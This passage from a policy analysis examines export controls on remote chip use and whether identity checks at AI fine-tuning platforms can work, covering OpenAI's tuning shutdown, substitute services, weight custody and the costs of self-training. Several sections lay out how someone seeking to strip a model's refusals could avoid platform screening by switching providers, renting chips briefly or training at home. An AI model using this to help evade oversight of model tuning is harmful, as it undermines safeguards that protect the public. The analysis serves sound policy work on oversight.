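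The bureau calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". In form, the rule still licenses hardware, and exporters have always had to consider what a buyer will do with it. This argument is strongest when a seller knows before shipping the chips that a data centre will use them for Chinese companies. It is weaker for chips already installed, because the bureau has to treat a new customer's login as a transfer of the machine. WilmerHale also note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

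The bureau's claim that its 2023 restriction always covered data centres with a Chinese company as their main remote user is more contentious still. It implies that some companies have been breaking the law for three years, and the bureau advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks them as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing as a service. A data centre that relied on the bureau's old guidance would have a good argument, but would have to make it against the agency that decides its licences.

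If a court accepted the argument about chips already installed and left the rest of the rule in force, the rules for a fine-tuning platform could depend on when its data centre bought the chips. Capacity installed before November 2026 could serve Chinese-owned customers without a new licence, unless this breached the older restriction. Sellers would still have to ask about such customers before shipping new chips.

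Congress could remove much of the doubt. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would extend the export-control law to foreign adversaries' use of technology such as AI chips through cloud services. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill. The bureau is taking comments on its own rule until 19 January, so it could still clarify how to count a shared pool and whether the control covers training a small adapter for a Chinese-owned customer.

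## Whether customers can train elsewhere

A check at a fine-tuning platform works only on customers who can't easily get the same training elsewhere. Customers' options changed in 2026, when OpenAI began closing one of the best-known tuning services to all customers, including those who had passed its checks.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer create training jobs. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to create training jobs.

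Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. In October OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each on 14 January 2027, along with every model tuned from them. A customer that tunes GPT-4.1 just before the tuning deadline will have little more than a week to use the result.

The published schedule gives no reason for the shutdown. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. Customers on OpenAI's forum guessed at other motives. One wondered in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether the company wanted to save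 money, and someone in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of chips.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for many ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. But Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, says in Sawers's article that the market has since split, with a few companies such as Cursor training more than ever while most developers leave the model unchanged and work on the prompts, tools and tests around it.

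A customer who switches from fine-tuning to prompting no longer trains anything and still sends requests to the model's developer. But better instruction-following doesn't help someone who wants to remove a model's refusals, so the customers that screening is meant to catch have more reason than most to look for another place to train.

### Closed models that customers can still tune

Microsoft's Azure cloud is the closest substitute for OpenAI's own service because it also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, written by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), invited new customers in February 2026 to bring their training data and keep using the code they had written for OpenAI. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the models on offer in May. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement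 fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to general sale, but only to customers it approves.

| Closed model and seller | Who can tune it | How long the tuned model lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Azure | Customers who started by 31 March 2026; training may end at any time after September 2026 | Until 31 March 2027 |
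| GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini on Azure | Azure customers, until the base model retires | One year after training ends |
| GPT-5 on Azure | Customers approved by Microsoft | Not stated |
| Microsoft's own MAI models | Microsoft's customers, some of them through direct engagements | Not stated |

Sawers adds that Google sells tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI and that Amazon sells tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. In August, AWS's troubleshooting page still had a warning for customers whose tuning jobs might break Anthropic's terms, which is consistent with Sawers's account of Bedrock.

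Customers who want to fine-tune OpenAI's newest models have no obvious place to do it. The most recent OpenAI model on Azure's fine-tuning list is GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and which OpenAI will remove from its own API on 11 December 2026. It is also the only one on the list that requires special approval. A customer who is refused can't simply go to OpenAI, where the tunable models in May were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, according to developers on the forum. Microsoft's strictest check therefore covers the product with the fewest substitutes, where a single company's check can have the most effect.

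Microsoft has also begun to sell tuning of models it built itself. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft decided in November 2026 to license the weights to customers for tuning. According to Microsoft's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, customers can at first get these licences only by working with its Frontier Company team. Microsoft (2026) described a similarly hands-on offer in June, in which its engineers would help define the task, run the tuning and deliver the finished system. A supplier this closely involved learns much more about the customer's purpose than it would from an identity document, but it couldn't afford the same involvement in a $200 job.

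### Open-weight models as substitutes

The firm in the running example has more choice because it wants an open-weight model. Azure's list in May included Llama 3.3 70B, which Together AI also tunes, as well as Qwen-32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Ministral-3B. Tinker offers other Qwen and GPT-OSS models. If one platform refused the firm, another could train the same model on the same documents.

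New companies keep entering the fine-tuning market, including suppliers to existing sellers. Crusoe, the cloud company that runs models for Thinking Machines Lab, launched its own tuning service in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes how a customer picks an open-weight model from a library, uploads a dataset and submits the job without reserving chips. A customer turned away by Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's tuning service, might therefore be able to train through Crusoe instead.

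Fine-tuning is harder to buy for the largest open-weight models. In May, Microsoft added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi 2.6 to Azure through Fireworks AI for customers to run, but it did not mention fine-tuning. Cursor did train a very large Kimi model, but it ran much of the training itself.

Whether an open-weight model is good enough depends on the job. Some evidence comes from customers who tuned Microsoft's own models. AT&T told Microsoft that its tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash, the smaller of two coding models, outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. AT&T says it uses the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex work. Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, tuned an unnamed Microsoft model to write code for such tests. The model's score rose from 66.1 to 83.6, also higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's. Microsoft selected these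 stories to sell the product, and The Indian Express cautions that the product's price advantage may partly reflect promotional discounts.

These models are closed, but the results probably carry over to open models of similar strength. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* reported in July that independent benchmarks put the MAI models of the time roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public. If tuning can make a model of about that strength outperform a leading one on a narrow task, then a customer who is refused service loses little by tuning an open model for such a task, and this includes a malicious customer who wants one dangerous skill. A customer who needs a model to handle unfamiliar problems across many subjects loses more.

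Governments could reduce the supply of open-weight models. According to the same article, the Trump administration reportedly planned to act against Chinese ones, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Restrictions might make American platforms drop the Chinese models, but they couldn't erase copies already downloaded, and American models such as Llama and GPT-OSS would remain available.

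### Who holds the tuned weights

A platform that keeps the tuned weights can monitor how the customer uses them and cut off access. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says the company monitors how customers use their tuned models. OpenAI's withdrawal also shows the extent of this control, since the company can switch off every tuned copy of GPT-4.1 on its servers at once on 14 January, and could switch off a single dangerous model on any day.

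That control also affects honest customers, who can lose a model they paid to tune. In the forum discussion of the withdrawal, a developer asked whether the money spent tuning GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste. Crusoe addresses this worry by returning the tuned weights in a standard file format and promising that they "stay yours". Customers who have lost a hosted model have a commercial reason to want the next one as a file, and once they have the file, the platform can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. OpenAI's decision may therefore move some tuning away from hosted models, the arrangement that allows the most oversight, although the company gave no sign of intending this.

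Tinker's terms let customers download "Available Weights", Thinking Machines Lab's term for open models that it specifies and the changes a customer makes to them. The terms exclude the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. Two customers of the same service can therefore be under very different oversight, depending on which base model they chose.

Tinker's terms also give the company some power over weights the customer hasn't yet downloaded. When an agreement ends normally, the customer has 30 days to export them, but the company doesn't promise this period to a customer it expels for breaking the rules. Expulsion doesn't affect weights the customer has already downloaded. To keep a customer from getting any weights, the company has to discover the problem before the first download, which for a small job may come within hours of the start of training.

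A firm that downloads its model's weights still needs hardware to run them. At the usual 16 bits per number, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the firm would need at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At Together AI's rental price of $3.99 per chip per hour, two H100s cost about $5,700 a month, more than 25 times the price of the tuning job. Many customers will prefer to pay a hosting company that spreads the cost of the base model over several users. That company can monitor requests, but it may know nothing about how the model was trained or why. Somebody who needs a harmful model for only one afternoon can avoid the hosting company by renting the two chips for about $8 an hour.

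### What it costs to do without a platform

The firm could also do the training itself on rented chips, which would take about 29 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. At $3.99 an hour, that is about $116. Together AI's tuning service charges $203 or $224 for the same job, so the firm would save $87 or $108 by renting. In August 2024, OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to tune GPT-4o, which would have made this job cost $2,500.

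The saving depends on running the chips efficiently. If the firm reached only 23% of peak speed, the rental would cost as much as the lower of the two service prices. One failed attempt that ran to the end would raise the bill to $233 and eliminate the saving. The firm also has to fit the model into memory, either by dividing it among several chips or by using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in about four bits each. With QLoRA, the 70 billion parameters take up roughly 35 gigabytes, which leaves room on a single H100 for the other data that training requires.

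A platform chooses the chips, installs compatible software, divides the model, saves progress and restarts the job after a fault, so the customer doesn't have to. Crusoe says that idle machines, hardware failures and scattered tools are the main drains on teams that do their own training, and that it stops charging when the model stops improving. Crusoe has an interest in making self-managed training sound difficult, but teams that do their own training do have to handle these tasks.

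Suppose an engineer who costs the firm $100 an hour needs two working days for setup. That is $1,600, about eight times the platform's price. If later runs needed no more of the engineer's time, the firm would have to repeat the job 15 to 19 times to recover that cost. A company that tunes once a quarter is better off using a platform, while one that tunes every day probably isn't. This matches the split Voss describes, in which heavy users have their own teams and clusters. AI coding tools may reduce the setup time, and with it the number of runs needed to break even.

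Smaller models can be fine-tuned without a cloud account. With QLoRA, the weights of gpt-oss-20b would take up about 10 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. Given enough time, a person with such a card could tune a model of that size at home, and no platform or cloud provider would have a record of the training.

### Whether customers would leave to avoid a check

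For an ordinary firm, an identity check is little work compared with two days of engineering. Even a business verification that took an employee several hours would be less work than learning to train alone. But the firm's easiest alternative is another platform, and switching takes very little work. Azure accepts the conversational data format used by OpenAI's API, and Baseten copied the names of Tinker's functions. A platform that introduced checks by itself could lose customers to a rival within a day. If every platform had to make the same checks, complying would be easier than any remaining alternative.

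Banking offers some support for this. Businesses kept their accounts after banks had to identify their customers, even though cash remained available, because running a company on cash is slow and awkward. The comparison is less reassuring about criminals. A business needs its bank every week, and an offender who uses a bank leaves a trail of transactions, but someone who wants a single harmful model has to put up with the inconvenience of managing the training themselves only once.

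A customer that moves to rented chips may still be identified, because it becomes the cloud's own customer. Investigators could no longer learn from the platform what data and base model the customer used, but they might still have its name. This would require clouds that rent out small numbers of chips, as well as fine-tuning platforms, to identify their customers. Egan and Heim proposed only light checks for customers who rent so few chips. The requirement still wouldn't cover people who trained on their own machines or with a foreign provider not subject to it.

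It is not known how many customers would move. None of the published accounts of OpenAI's 2025 identity check described earlier gives the number of customers who left because of it, and the one developer who objected to showing an ID is an anecdote. OpenAI required an ID for one kind of tuning but apparently not for another, so it could count the customers who stopped at the request and see whether they chose the unchecked option instead. Other platforms could report how many new customers arrived after OpenAI closed its service to newcomers on 7 May. That would measure how easily tuning customers change supplier, though people avoiding a check might behave differently from customers leaving a service that was shutting down.
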